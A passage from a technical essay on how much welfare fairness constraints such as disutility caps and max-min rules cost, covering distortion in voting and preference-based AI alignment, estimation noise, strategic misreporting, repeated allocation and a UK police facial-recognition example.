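The 2025 study had mixed results with Gemma-2-2B on the world survey. The methods were often nearly equal at predicting how people's answers would divide. In a ranking test, training on the minimum scored 0.53 on average and 0.44 for the worst-served group. Training on the average did better on both, scoring 0.58 and 0.47. A training rule that protects the worst-served group therefore doesn't guarantee that the trained model will protect it.

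### Protecting the least satisfied person without retraining

A system can also look for a fairer response without retraining the model. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2025) built a statement on a political issue piece by piece and kept the versions that best suited the least satisfied person. They measured fit by perplexity, which is low when a language model given a person's opinion assigns the statement a high probability. The least satisfied person's perplexity averaged 2.87 with their best search method and 6.35 when they chose the best of four complete statements.

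This advantage is partly built in, because the search used the same measure as the evaluation. In a separate test with 42 people's opinions on abortion, the model's likelihoods correlated only weakly to moderately with how much people said they agreed with a statement. The figures also describe only the least satisfied person, so they don't measure how much anyone else lost.

### When language models allocate things themselves

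*Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) asked models including GPT-4o to divide indivisible items, sometimes along with money. The models tended to favour economic efficiency over fairness unless the task explicitly called for fairness, and they tolerated large inequalities.

In *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) had 20 language models assign questions to 12 smaller models of differing ability. The study treated each assignment as a work opportunity. Efficiency was the number of correct answers per unit of computing cost, and equality was 1 minus the Gini coefficient, so 1 means every smaller model got the same number of assignments. The table compares some of the 20 models with three simple rules.

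| Allocator | Equality | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Favour those with the best record | 0.250 | 122.2 |
| Favour those with the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.9 |
| Choose at random | 0.817 | 33.8 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 0.446 | 69.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 0.594 | 53.9 |
| GPT-5-High | 0.415 | 44.3 |
| Grok-4-0709 | 0.619 | 34.9 |

The rule that shared tasks almost equally was 68% less efficient than the rule that favoured the best performers. Shi and colleagues call the language models strongly utilitarian, but even the most efficient one reached 57% of the efficiency of the best simple rule. Grok-4 was less equal and less efficient than the rule that favoured those with the fewest tasks. The results were poor partly because some models relied too much on the recipients' initial ratings and too little on their actual performance.

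Instructions changed how models traded efficiency for equality. In a test of ten models, threatening a penalty for inequality raised equality by 0.08 on average and lowered efficiency by 6.3, or about 12%. Claude Sonnet 4 gained 0.23 in equality and lost 26% of its efficiency. Limiting a model to a one-sentence explanation lowered equality instead, from 0.59 to 0.45 for DeepSeek-V3.

These losses fall on whoever needs correct answers, and don't reduce the recipients' total welfare. If an assignment is a benefit, each one benefits exactly one recipient, so sharing a fixed number of assignments equally leaves the total benefit unchanged. A full measure of welfare would have to include both the recipients and the people who need correct answers.

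### When language models judge their own share

*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) tested language models as recipients rather than allocators. Each model played one of four people who had divided ten items, such as pirates sharing treasure. It either said whether its own share was acceptable or chose whether to swap with somebody else. The researchers compared the models' answers with those of 150 human participants given the same cases.

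The models usually applied a stricter standard than people did. They nearly always accepted envy-free shares, but they accepted shares that met only a weaker guarantee, such as the maximin share, much less often. People accepted shares of this weaker kind about half the time, while advanced reasoning models almost never did. The models' answers matched those of individual people in 55% to 67% of cases, and newer or larger models did not match more often.

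The models made more than 80% of the swaps that would benefit both sides, while people made less than half. A substantial fraction of people made swaps that helped someone else at their own expense, but most models never did. Among models whose reasoning the researchers could examine, the criterion depended on how the question was worded. When shown only their own share and asked whether it was acceptable, these models mostly checked whether it was at least a quarter of the total value. When asked whether to swap, they mostly considered their own gain, unless the division was already envy-free.

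The study measured judgments of fairness, not welfare, but a strict fairness standard can affect welfare. A model negotiating for someone might insist on a quarter of the total even when no division can give everyone that much. It could then reject a deal that the person would have accepted and that would have left everyone better off.

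## Do the bounds hold when disutilities are only estimated?

The proofs so far treat everyone's disutility as a known number. An AI system usually has to infer it from clicks, ratings, comparisons or proxies such as complaints, and people who never use the system may leave no data. The bounds still hold for the inferred numbers, but they apply to people's actual welfare only if those numbers share a common scale and their errors are limited.

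### One scale for everyone

Adding up disutilities requires a common unit, and capping them also requires a common zero. If Ann's disutility is 5 units higher under every plan, the same plan still has the lowest total, but Ann may now be over the cap.

Ann's choices can show that she minds one change of plan twice as much as another, but not how strongly she minds either one compared with other people, because someone who felt everything ten times as strongly would make the same choices.

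A common remedy is to divide each person's disutility by the worst they could suffer, much as the max-min theorem divides utilities by each person's maximum. This can change who counts as worst off:

| | Plan P | Plan Q | Worst under any plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 6 | 5 | 12 |
| Ben | 3 | 5 | 5 |

In the original units, Ann is worst off under plan P. A cap of 5 rules out plan P in favor of plan Q, which raises total disutility from 9 to 10. If each person's disutility is instead measured as a share of their worst possible outcome, Ann bears 50% under plan P and Ben bears 60%, so Ben is worst off. Plan Q would put him at 100%, so plan P becomes the minimax solution. Plan P has the lower total on both scales, so after rescaling no achievable cap causes any loss. The first scale assumes that a unit means the same for both people, and the second assumes that their worst outcomes are equally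 bad.

Economists and philosophers disagree about whether anything could settle which scale is right. Lionel Robbins argued in the 1930s that no observation can test whether one person's satisfaction exceeds another's, so such comparisons are value judgments. Harsanyi thought that people make these comparisons all the time, by imagining themselves in someone else's place with that person's tastes. Amartya Sen argued that rough limits on how one person's scale converts into another's are enough to rank some options. Rawls avoided the problem by comparing people's income, liberties and opportunities instead of their utility.

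*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) justifies adding up utilities with Harsanyi's 1955 theorem. The theorem shows that if society's preferences are rational, and society is indifferent whenever everyone in it is, those preferences must follow a weighted sum of individual utilities. But it doesn't determine the weights. Doubling Ann's utilities and halving her weight gives the same ranking, so the data can't separate the scale of her utilities from her weight.

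Sen's idea of rough limits leads to a bound for caps. Suppose one real unit of disutility shows up in the data as anything from $a$ to $b$ units, depending on the person. A cap of $D$ on the recorded numbers is then a set of personal caps between $D/b$ and $D/a$. If the cap rules out the true optimum, somebody there has a recorded burden above $D$. If that person's units convert at a rate of $s$, they really bear more than $D/s$, and so does the group as a whole. Under the cap, they bear at most $D/s$ and everyone else at most $D/a$. Since $s$ is at most $b$,

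$$\frac{\text{actual total under the cap}}{\text{least actual total}} \ <\ 1 + (n-1)\,\frac{b}{a}.$$

The limit is the general one of $n$ when everyone's units are equal, and 37 for ten people whose units differ by up to a factor of 4. Even when the cap doesn't bind, minimising the wrong total can raise the actual total by a factor of up to $b/a$.

*PEBS* (2026) reports that people use a 0-to-100 scale differently when they rate AI responses, so a model trained on their pooled scores fits an average rater who matches no actual person. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some answers come from people who had no preference until they were asked.

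### What rankings leave out

Many systems know only which options people prefer, and not how strongly. Voting theorists call the resulting loss distortion. If $W(x)$ is the average utility of option $x$ and a rule $f$ sees only rankings or comparisons, then

$$\text{distortion}(f) = \sup \frac{\max_x W(x)}{W(\text{the option } f \text{ picks})},$$

where the supremum covers all utilities that fit what the rule can see. A distortion of 1 means no loss.

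*Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example. Half the voters prefer option a and half prefer b, so a rule that uses only these preferences could reasonably pick a. But a's supporters may be almost indifferent, with a utility of about 1/2 for each option, while b's supporters have a utility of 1 for b and 0 for a. The average utility of b is then about 3/4, three times the 1/4 for a.

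Theorists often assume that each person's utilities over the $m$ options add up to 1. The best possible distortion for a rule that picks a single winner then grows in proportion to $m^2$, and plurality voting achieves this rate. Its winner is the first choice of at least $1/m$ of the voters, each of whom gets a utility of at least $1/m$ from it, so its average utility is at least $1/m^2$. The Borda rule, which awards points by rank, has distortion with no upper limit. Rules that choose the winner by lottery can achieve lower distortion. *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting* (Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues, 2022) presents the first rule whose distortion grows only as $\sqrt{m}$, the slowest rate possible.

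Protecting the worst-off person is harder when only rankings are known. Suppose there are 101 options and 100 people, each with a different first choice, and everyone's second choice is the one remaining option. Any lottery gives somebody's first choice a chance of at most 1%. That person may care about nothing else, and so have an expected utility of at most 0.01, while everyone else likes their top two options equally. Choosing the shared second option two thirds of the time and that person's favourite otherwise would give everyone at least 1/3. With $m$ options, the same construction gives a distortion of at least $(m-1)/3$. Picking an option uniformly at random guarantees everyone $1/m$, so the best possible distortion is at most $m$.

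Proportional fairness needs less information. Ebadian and colleagues prove that a lottery based on rankings can achieve it to within a factor of order $\log m$.

All these results concern worst cases. *Optimal Voting* (2026) instead looks for rules that maximise various kinds of welfare as elections grow large. For the welfare of the worst-off voter, it lists Veto, which picks the option that the fewest voters rank last, although Veto's worst-case distortion for total utility is unbounded.

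The losses are much smaller if each person's disutility is their distance from the chosen option, as when a city decides where to put a library. The lowest possible distortion for picking a single winner is then 3. *Half Veto, Half Maximal Lottery, Five-halves Distortion* (Ye, 2026) lowered the best known figure for lotteries from 2.753 to 2.5, and no lottery can do better than about 2.11.

When disutilities are distances, the worst-off person's disutility is also bounded. Suppose the best site is within a distance $R$ of everyone, and the city picks any site that somebody ranks first. That person is at least as close to the chosen site as to the best one, so they are within $R$ of both. The two sites are therefore at most $2R$ apart, and nobody is more than $3R$ from the chosen one. If the options are the voters' own locations, as in *Metric Distortion in Peer Selection* (2025), nobody is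 more than $2R$ from whichever one the rule picks.

Many harms don't behave like distances, however. Two streets can both be quiet when lorries use a third, but another route may keep one of them quiet and send the lorries down the other. This can't happen with distances, because two people who are both close to one site can't differ much in how far they are from another.

### Distortion in preference-based alignment

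Language models learn from comparisons that are partly random, and the randomness carries some information about intensity, because people choose more consistently when they care more. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much this helps. They assume that every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and that a user prefers response $x$ to response $y$ with probability

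$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(u(x) - u(y))}}.$$

This is the Bradley–Terry model, and a larger $\beta$ means more consistent choices. If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}},$$

however many users take part. The limit is 1.08 at $\beta = 1$, 2.53 at $\beta = 5$ and 5.0 at $\beta = 10$.

The loss arises because a person's choice can't be more than certain, however intensely they care. Suppose $\beta = 5$ and 2.5% of users get a utility of 1 from response a and nothing from any other. Everyone else gets nothing from a and 0.01 from every other response. Users split almost exactly in half on every pair of responses, so the comparisons don't reveal that a has an average utility of about 0.025 while every other response has less than 0.01.

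Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves the limit exactly. It looks for a mix of responses that no other permitted mix beats in more than half of comparisons. The proof uses straight lines to bound the Bradley–Terry curve. If $U(x)$ is average utility and $p(x, y)$ the share of users who prefer $x$ to $y$, then

$$p(x, y) - \tfrac12 \ \le\ \beta\left(\tfrac14\, U(x) - \ell\, U(y)\right), \qquad \ell = \frac{1}{2\beta}\cdot\frac{1 - e^{-\beta}}{1 + e^{-\beta}}.$$

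NLHF's mix wins at least half its comparisons with the best mix, so the left-hand side is at least zero. The best average utility is therefore at most $1/(4\ell)$ times NLHF's, which is the limit above.

Ordinary RLHF does worse. Its distortion is at least about $\beta$ when $\beta$ is large, and it can grow exponentially with $\beta$ when training has to keep the model close to its starting point. In Gölz and colleagues' example, people mostly compare two responses with a third that the starting model almost never produces. The reward model then ranks the first two wrongly, and the trained model can realistically produce only those two. For some ways of pairing responses, the distortion is unbounded.

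*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, a follow-up by Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, attributes the exponential loss to a mismatch between the responses people compare and the ones the starting model writes. When the two match and training limits extreme rewards, RLHF's distortion is within a constant factor of the best possible.

Average distortion can be low even when one group loses a lot. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the NLHF bound to every group on a list at once, even when groups overlap, by letting the model answer members of different groups differently. Halving the size of the smallest group roughly doubles the number of users the method needs. In a test with people's ratings of four coffees, the worst group's distortion averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for NLHF. The guarantee is relative to the best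 that a single mix of responses could do for each group, so it sets no floor on anyone's utility.

These results all assume that $\beta$ is the same for everyone, which is also an assumption about how to compare people's utilities. Suppose two users both value one response 0.2 more than another, but one has a $\beta$ of 5 and the other, a more careful reader, has a $\beta$ of 10. They choose the better response 73% and 88% of the time, respectively. A system that assumes a $\beta$ of 5 for both would estimate that the careful reader cares twice as much about the difference.

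### How distortion and the price of a cap combine

Distortion comes from not knowing people's utilities, so it arises even without a cap and is separate from the loss the cap causes. If the system can tell which options the cap permits, the share of utility it is guaranteed to keep is the share kept under the cap divided by the distortion. The NLHF proof holds for any closed, convex set of permitted policies, including a capped one. With $\beta = 5$, distortion is at most 2.53, so under a cap that loses a ninth of total utility, the system keeps at least $8/9 \div 2.53$, or 35%, of the greatest total utility possible without the cap.

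It is hard to tell which policies the cap permits, because a person's choices between options reveal only differences in their disutility. Adding the same amount to all of a person's disutilities changes none of their choices, so even an unlimited number of choices can't show whether their disutility is below a fixed cap.

Wojtowicz and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring each person's welfare relative to a model that picks responses at random. They estimated the preferences of 2,387 people from their comparisons of language-model responses. Both the utilitarian optimum and ordinary RLHF left some people worse off than random choice would. A welfare floor for each person prevented this, but average welfare fell as the floor rose, because of a small number of people whose floors were binding.

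The two losses don't always compound, because spreading the benefits hedges against not knowing who cares most. In the example with two evenly matched options, tossing a coin gives both sides an equal chance and cuts the worst-case factor from 3 to 1.5. Ebadian and colleagues' $\sqrt{m}$ rule also works by giving large groups a good chance of an option they rank highly.

### Random errors

Now suppose the scale is right but each estimate contains an independent, normally distributed error $z_i$ with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. A cap depends on the largest estimate, which tends to be too high because it often belongs to someone with a large positive error. For any $t > 0$,

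$$e^{\,t\,\mathbb{E}[\max_i z_i]} \ \le\ \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\,t \max_i z_i}\right] \ \le\ \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\left[e^{\,t z_i}\right] = n\, e^{\sigma^2 t^2/2}.$$

Taking logarithms gives $\mathbb{E}[\max_i z_i] \le (\ln n)/t + \sigma^2 t/2$. The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2 \ln n}/\sigma$, so

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\max_i z_i\right] \ \le\ \sigma\sqrt{2 \ln n}.$$

On average, the largest estimate therefore exceeds the true largest disutility by at most 2.1 standard deviations of the noise for ten people, 3.7 for a thousand and 5.3 for a million. The overstatement is greatest when many people are about equally badly off, so noise biases the choice against plans that spread harm evenly.

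In the ten-street example, suppose the cap is 9.5 and the estimation errors have a standard deviation of 0.5. Plan B meets the cap because it puts 9 units on every street, but all ten of its estimates fall below 9.5 only 18% of the time. Plan A breaks the cap by putting 10 units on one street, yet it passes 16% of the time.

Searching through many plans introduces the opposite error. Suppose the system considers ten versions of plan A, each with a different busy street. If the errors are independent, there is an 82% chance that at least one version appears to meet the cap. The system would then choose that version over plan B because its estimated total is far lower.

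A safety margin guards against this. To be sure with probability $1 - \delta$ that a given plan keeps everyone within $D$, the operator can require every estimate to be at most

$$D - \sigma\sqrt{2 \ln(n/\delta)}.$$

For a search through $K$ plans, $nK$ replaces $n$. The margin has the same effect on welfare as a tighter cap, so if plans can be mixed, each unit of margin raises total disutility by at least the shadow price.

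Suppose the system can divide its days between plans A and B, the cap on each street's average is 9.5, and $\sigma$ is 0.1. To be 95% sure that the true averages meet the cap, the operator needs a margin of 0.33. This margin raises the total from 50 to 76, even if the estimates turn out to be exact. If $\sigma$ were 0.16, the margin would be more than 0.5 and no mixture would qualify, although many actually meet the cap. Only the busy street is near the cap, so the operator can allow for one error instead of ten, which cuts the margin to 0.16 and the total to 63.

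The general limit of $n$ still holds, because it applies to any cap that some option meets. The operator's own bound, the cap divided by average disutility, is also fairly robust to estimation error. In the earlier delivery example with 2,000 households, errors with a standard deviation of 2 would shift the average of 3 by about 0.04.

An alternative to a margin is partial pooling, which *PEBS* describes as the classical fix for differences between raters. It pulls each person's estimate towards the group average, more strongly when there is little data about that person. This reduces false alarms but can also hide real breaches of the cap. If the average burden is 4 and the method weights the person and the group equally, someone who really bears 10 gets an estimate of about 7, which is below a cap of 8.

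How much error to expect depends on the decision and the amount of data. In the kidney-allocation data that Wojtowicz and colleagues used, people who saw the same question twice changed their answer 6.9% of the time. The researchers also estimated how much each person's participation affected everyone else's welfare, separately from two random halves of the data. The correlation between the two sets of estimates was 0.90 for kidney allocation, with about 480 comparisons per person. It was 0.39 for language-model responses, with 57 comparisons per person, and 0.08 for trolley problems, with 69.

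### Overstated harm

People may also exaggerate their disutility, and a cap rewards them for it. Suppose plan G puts 8 units of disutility on one street and none on the other nine, while plan H puts 2 units on every street. With a cap of 9, the system picks plan G because its total is 8 rather than 20. If the residents of the burdened street claim 9.1 units under plan G, the cap rules it out and the system picks plan H. Their burden falls from 8 to 2, and the total rises by 12. Without the cap, they would have to claim more than 20 units to change the decision.

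Researchers have studied this problem most fully for choosing a location on a line. *Strategyproof Approximation Mechanisms for Location on Networks* (2009) suggests minimising total distance for a library and the largest distance for a fire station. For the library, choosing the median of the reported locations is optimal and strategyproof, meaning that nobody can gain by lying. For the fire station, the best site is the midpoint between the two households farthest apart, and *Mechanism Design for Facility Location Problems* (2021) points out that either of them can pull it closer by exaggerating. If they live at 0 and 10, the first can claim to live at −10, which moves the station from 5 to 0.

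A strategyproof rule that picks a site without randomizing can guarantee, at best, that the largest distance is no more than twice the minimum possible. *Approximately Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location* (2013) reports that a lottery lowers this ratio to 3/2, the best possible. The lottery picks the midpoint half the time and each of the two extreme reports a quarter of the time. If the household at 0 claims to live one unit further left, the midpoint moves half a unit closer to it, which cuts its expected distance by 1/4. But a quarter of the time the station goes to the false address, one unit away, which adds 1/4 back.

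Preference training has the same weakness. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) show that raters can gain by misreporting their preferences under both MaxMin-RLHF and a method that maximises total welfare. With the second method, one dishonest rater can make the trained model almost arbitrarily bad by claiming a strong preference about a feature that nobody cares about. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that under ordinary RLHF, when raters' choices are partly random, a rater always gains by overstating the strength of a preference.

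Strategyproof rules also lose welfare. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that, without further assumptions, a strategyproof method with $k$ raters can guarantee at most $1/k$ of the greatest total welfare. One such rule picks a rater at random and follows their preferences, so raters have no reason to lie. But it ignores how strong preferences are, so a majority with a slight preference can override a minority with much at stake. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the rule's worst-case loss has no limit, though they found that it lost only a limited share of welfare in four real datasets, where such extreme conflicts didn't arise.

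Kleine Buening and colleagues also propose taking the median of the raters' estimated preferences on each feature. Under extra assumptions about which outcomes the model can produce, raters then gain little by lying, and total welfare approaches its maximum as the number of raters and the amount of data grow. But the median is a poor basis for a cap because it doesn't reflect extreme reports, including honest ones from the people suffering most.

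Payments can remove the incentive to lie when the aim is the lowest total disutility, but charging people who report serious harm would defeat the purpose of protecting them. An operator can also cap something an inspector can measure, such as decibels at the window or minutes of delay. This gives residents less room to exaggerate and puts everyone on one scale, but it ignores that the same noise bothers a light sleeper more than a heavy sleeper.

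## Do the bounds hold for large populations and repeated decisions?

For a million people, the theorem on max-min fairness allows a loss of 99.9996% of total utility, and the general limit for a disutility cap allows total disutility to rise almost a millionfold. Both limits hold at that size, but they are too loose to be much use to an operator. A cap on group averages has a more useful limit, which depends on the size of the groups rather than the number of people.

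### Caps on group averages

Suppose everyone belongs to exactly one group and no group's average disutility may exceed $D$. Let a group with a share $p$ of the population break this cap at the utilitarian optimum. Even if nobody else suffers at all, the average over the whole population is then more than $pD$. Under the cap, every group averages at most $D$, so the whole population does too. Therefore

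$$\text{cost ratio} \ <\ \frac{D}{pD} = \frac{1}{p}.$$

If the group makes up 2% of the population ($p = 0.02$), the cap multiplies total disutility by less than 50, whether the system affects a thousand people or a hundred million. If several groups exceed the cap, $p$ is their combined share.

The limit is tight. Suppose a city of a million people has only two plans to choose from. One puts 9.01 units of disutility on each of the 20,000 residents of a port district and none on anyone else, and the other puts 9 units on everybody. A cap of 9 on group averages rules out the first plan, and the second has 49.9 times as much total disutility.

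Groups can overlap as long as some of them, such as the age groups, together include everyone exactly once. If some people belong to no group, the limit doesn't hold, because the cap doesn't restrict their burden.

A similar bound holds for benefits. If $m$ equally large groups have the same highest achievable average utility and the options can be mixed, the max-min theorem applies with groups in place of people. Maximizing the lowest group average among five groups then loses at most 44.4%, however many people they contain. If the groups differ in size, the lottery argument used for individuals limits the loss to at most $1 - 1/m$.

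This better limit comes with weaker protection. The port district would still average 9 units per resident if 100 residents bore 1,800 units each and the other 19,900 bore none.

A cap on a group's average error rate can allow a much higher rate for some of its members, as a test of face-search software shows. UK police use the software to compare a person's photo with custody photographs in the Police National Database. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) measured how often a search for somebody who isn't in the database still returns a match. At one setting, this false positive rate was 0.04% for white subjects, 4.0% for Asian subjects and 5.5% for Black subjects. Among Black subjects, it was 0.4% for men and 9.9% for women. A cap of 6% on each ethnic group's rate would therefore have allowed this setting.

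The designer can cap the disutility of smaller groups, but halving a group's share of the population doubles the limit on the cost ratio. With one person per group, the limit is $n$ again.

### Rotating the burden

Suppose the freight system in the ten-street example runs for 100 days, and the lorries in plan A can use any of the ten streets with the same effect. The system can then use plan A every day and move the lorries to a different street each morning. A daily cap of 9 rules this out because some street bears 10 units each day, so the system must use plan B every day.

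| | Plan B every day | Plan A with rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Worst single day for any street | 9 | 10 |
| Each street's total after 100 days | 900 | 100 |
| Total for all streets | 9,000 | 1,000 |

The daily cap lowers each street's disutility by one unit on its ten worst days but raises its total by 800 units. A cap of anywhere from 100 to 900 units on each street's running total over the whole period would allow rotation, with no loss of welfare. Unlike a daily lottery, rotation also guarantees each street its low total.

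The general limit still holds. If the daily cap multiplies disutility by less than $n$ on each day when it binds, it also does so over the whole period. But the limit doesn't show that everyone would prefer a different rule.

A running total can also protect people throughout the period. Under rotation, no street has borne more than $t + 9$ units after $t$ days, and some street must have borne at least $t$. The worst-off street is therefore never more than 9 units above the lowest level possible. *Perpetually Fair Assignments Via Balanced Sequences of Permutations* (2026) studies similar rotations without lotteries or payments, in which each person gets one item a day and the fairness guarantee must hold after every day.

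Rotation is harder to plan when people want different things. In *Fairness in Repeated Matching*, Lim, Neoh and Teh (2025) study a system that gives each person one item per round. The system can aim to maximize the lowest total utility at the end or after every round. With two people, some sequence of assignments always achieves both aims, but with three or more there may be no such sequence.

Here is a small case with three people who share three machines for two days:

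| | Machine a | Machine b | Machine c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Cat | 0 | 2 | 1 |

On the first day, the worst-off person can get at most 1, and only if Cat gets machine c. Cat's two-day total can then be at most 3. If Cat instead uses machine b on both days while Ann and Ben take turns with machine a, all three finish with 4, but either Ann or Ben gets nothing on the first day.

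Lim and colleagues prove that finding the best sequence is computationally hard even for two rounds. Their approximation methods miss the best minimum by an amount that doesn't grow with the number of rounds, so the error per round shrinks towards zero.

Choosing well in each round separately can also leave everybody worse off. *Repeated Fair Allocation of Indivisible Items* (2023) has an example with two items, worth 4 and 5 to person A and 3 and 9 to person B. If A gets the second item and B gets the first, their utilities are 5 and 3. No other division in that round is better for both, but repeating this division in a second round gives totals of 10 and 6. If A instead gets both items in one round and only the first item in the next, the totals are 13 and 9.

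### When a daily cap costs no more than a cumulative one

Rotation helps in the ten-street example because the system can't spread plan A's small burden within a single day. *Fairness over Time in Dynamic Resource Allocation with an Application in Healthcare* (Lodi, Olivier and colleagues, 2021) proves that repetition can't improve fairness when the set of options is convex and each person's benefit is a linear function of the option chosen. In that case, the average of the options used over many days is itself an option, which a decision-maker could have used every day.

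The same argument applies to caps. If the options are the same each day and mixing them within a day mixes their disutilities, the lowest achievable total disutility is the same under a cap on the daily average as under a cap on each day. A cumulative cap therefore improves welfare over a daily cap mainly when decisions are indivisible or the options change from day to day. Ride-hailing has both features, which helps explain why drivers could catch up in later rounds with almost no loss.

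Lodi and colleagues also show how long it can take for turns to even out. In one example, a single indivisible item is available each round, worth 2 units to one person and 1 to another. Both can have 2 units after three rounds if the first person gets the item once and the second gets it twice. With three people who value the item at 2, 3 and 5, exact equality takes 31 rounds. Practical limits can make equality even harder to reach. In their main application, placing ambulances around a city, the planner can't move too many vehicles from one day to the next.

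There is another reason why applying a strict rule to every decision can lose little welfare. *Individual Fairness in Hindsight* (2018) studies decisions about a stream of people, where similar people must get similar treatment. One version of this rule compares each decision with past and future ones, and a looser version compares it only with past ones. The total gain from the looser version never exceeds a constant, however long the system runs, so using the best fixed rule throughout is close to optimal.

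### When each decision needs its own cap

Lodi and colleagues assume that it makes sense to add up benefits from different rounds. This is reasonable for small delays or lost earnings, but not for irreversible harm. If 10 units of noise in one day permanently damage someone's hearing, nine quiet days don't restore it.

In principle, the disutilities should already include this damage. Suppose it adds 200 units each time it happens. Rotation then totals at least 21,000 units over 100 days, compared with 9,000 under plan B. That makes plan B the utilitarian optimum, so the daily cap loses no welfare. A separate cap on each decision matters most when the operator doesn't trust its estimates of serious harm, or believes that no reduction in disutility elsewhere could justify such harm.

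A cumulative cap also works only if the same people stay long enough to benefit from it. Someone who rents a room on the busy street for one day bears 10 units and leaves before the nine quiet days that follow. People may also have a legal claim as soon as a decision treats them badly. *Algorithmic Challenges in Ensuring Fairness at the Time of Decision* (2021) makes this argument about prices, where a company that experiments may charge similar customers different amounts. Its rule requires each decision to be fair when the company makes it but lets later decisions become more favourable, which leaves some room for learning.

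Many intermediate rules are possible. *Temporal Fairness in Multiwinner Voting* (2023) separates global standards, which apply to the whole period and can allow very unequal single steps, from local standards, which apply to each step or interval. *Remembering to Be Fair* (2023) defines periodic fairness, which checks people's situations at regular intervals. Rotation passes a check every ten days, because each street has then borne exactly the same amount, but under a daily check it looks unequal nine days out of ten.

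An operator can also use two caps, such as 10 units on any day and 100 units over 100 days. Together they permit rotation but rule out a plan that puts a street's whole burden on a single day.

### Decisions that change later options

So far, each day has started with the same options. But a lender's decisions change people's credit scores, and so who will be a good customer later. *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections* models a lender that gains when a borrower repays and loses when one defaults. Repayment raises the borrower's score and default lowers it. The fairness rule limits the gap between two groups' average scores at the end of a period of one or more rounds of loans.

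In a single round, the relative loss can approach 100% as the permitted gap shrinks to zero, even if the two groups start with almost identical scores. Over many rounds, the relative loss can become very small. Suppose a repaid loan earns the lender 1 unit and raises the borrower's score by one point, while a default costs the lender 2 units and lowers the score by one point. A single loan to someone with a 60% chance of repaying loses 0.2 units on average. But it also raises their score by 0.2 points on average, and a higher score makes them more likely to repay later loans, which can earn back the initial loss.

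In a simulation with a million borrowers and 100 rounds, this investment policy reduced the gap between groups and earned more than a policy that maximised immediate profit. The short-term policy was therefore not optimal over the whole period, and a price measured against it would have been negative.

But the proofs need strong assumptions. In one version, the people who receive loans must already be very unlikely to default. In another, the lender sees the results of many loans to each person before updating that person's score. The permitted gap must also be large enough to cover differences caused by people who never get loans. Since utility here means the lender's profit, the result doesn't show that borrowers' total welfare rises.

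The bounds on the welfare lost to a cap can still apply when decisions have lasting effects, but only if each option is a plan for the whole period and includes everyone's later disutility. A bound calculated one day at a time leaves those effects out.

### People who adapt or disobey

The bounds assume that the decision-maker has what Bertsimas and colleagues call "absolute control." These bounds apply to the planned outcome and don't account for what people do with the plan.

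Suppose the freight system chooses plan B to meet a cap of 9, but some drivers ignore their instructions and take the street they know best. That street now bears 12 units and the others 8 each. The total is 84, still more than eight times the minimum of 10, and the cap has failed as well. If people's responses can push somebody $e$ units over the cap, the general limit on the cost ratio rises from $n$ to

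$$n\left(1 + \frac{e}{D}\right),$$

or 13.3 in this example. The formula assumes that even the best outcome the system could actually bring about would put somebody above $D$.

An operator can sometimes predict the responses and include them in the calculation. *Desirable Effort Fairness and Optimality Trade-offs in Strategic Learning* (Efthymiou, Fedorova and Podimata, 2025) studies scoring rules that give people a reason to change their behaviour. Groups differ in how hard it is for them to change and how much they know about the rule. The designer must keep the groups' incentives for useful effort within a set distance of each other. The paper bounds the resulting loss in accuracy or welfare, using estimates of these differences. In its experiments, the loss was largest when groups differed most in the behaviour the rule was meant to encourage.

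If the people who use a system can change its rule, they may weaken the protection it gives, as happened with the face-search software. UK police chiefs learned in September 2024 that the software was more likely to suggest wrong matches for women, Black people and people aged 40 or under. The National Police Chiefs' Council then raised the similarity score required for a match, which greatly reduced the bias. It reversed the decision a month later, after police forces complained about losing leads. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that the higher threshold had cut the share of searches with a potential match from 56% to 14%.

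This is a fall of 75%, but the loss of useful leads is smaller because some of the missing matches would have been wrong. In the National Physical Laboratory's test, the system produced no false positives at a threshold of 0.9 and found 91.9% of the people who were in the database, compared with 99.9% without a threshold. Most of the test photos were of good quality, so the loss of correct matches may be greater with blurred images from real investigations. The higher threshold also affected groups unevenly, with the system finding 98% of Asian subjects, 91% of white subjects and 87% of Black subjects.

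A limit on wrong facial recognition matches controls only part of the harm, because officers decide what to do next. The Home Office's *Summary* (2025) explains that trained staff must check each match and look for other evidence. But according to Bot Mutiny's *UK Police Inspectors Warn Retrospective Facial Recognition Risks Wrongful Arrests* (2026), which draws on a Guardian report, police inspectors found in November 2026 that some investigators didn't know this. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on the results and took inappropriate action. The inspectors also found that the algorithm still wrongly flagged people from ethnic minorities more often.

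The welfare lost to a cap can shrink if a better option becomes available. The Home Office has bought a replacement algorithm that, in tests, could run without significant differences between demographic groups. Its *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) also announces plans for an independent watchdog, which might make it harder for users to undo a protection privately.

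### People the system doesn't count

A cap protects only the people whose disutility the operator measures. If the freight company surveys nine of the ten streets and leaves out the busy one, plan A appears to harm nobody. It therefore meets any cap, and the company would report that the cap causes no loss of welfare.

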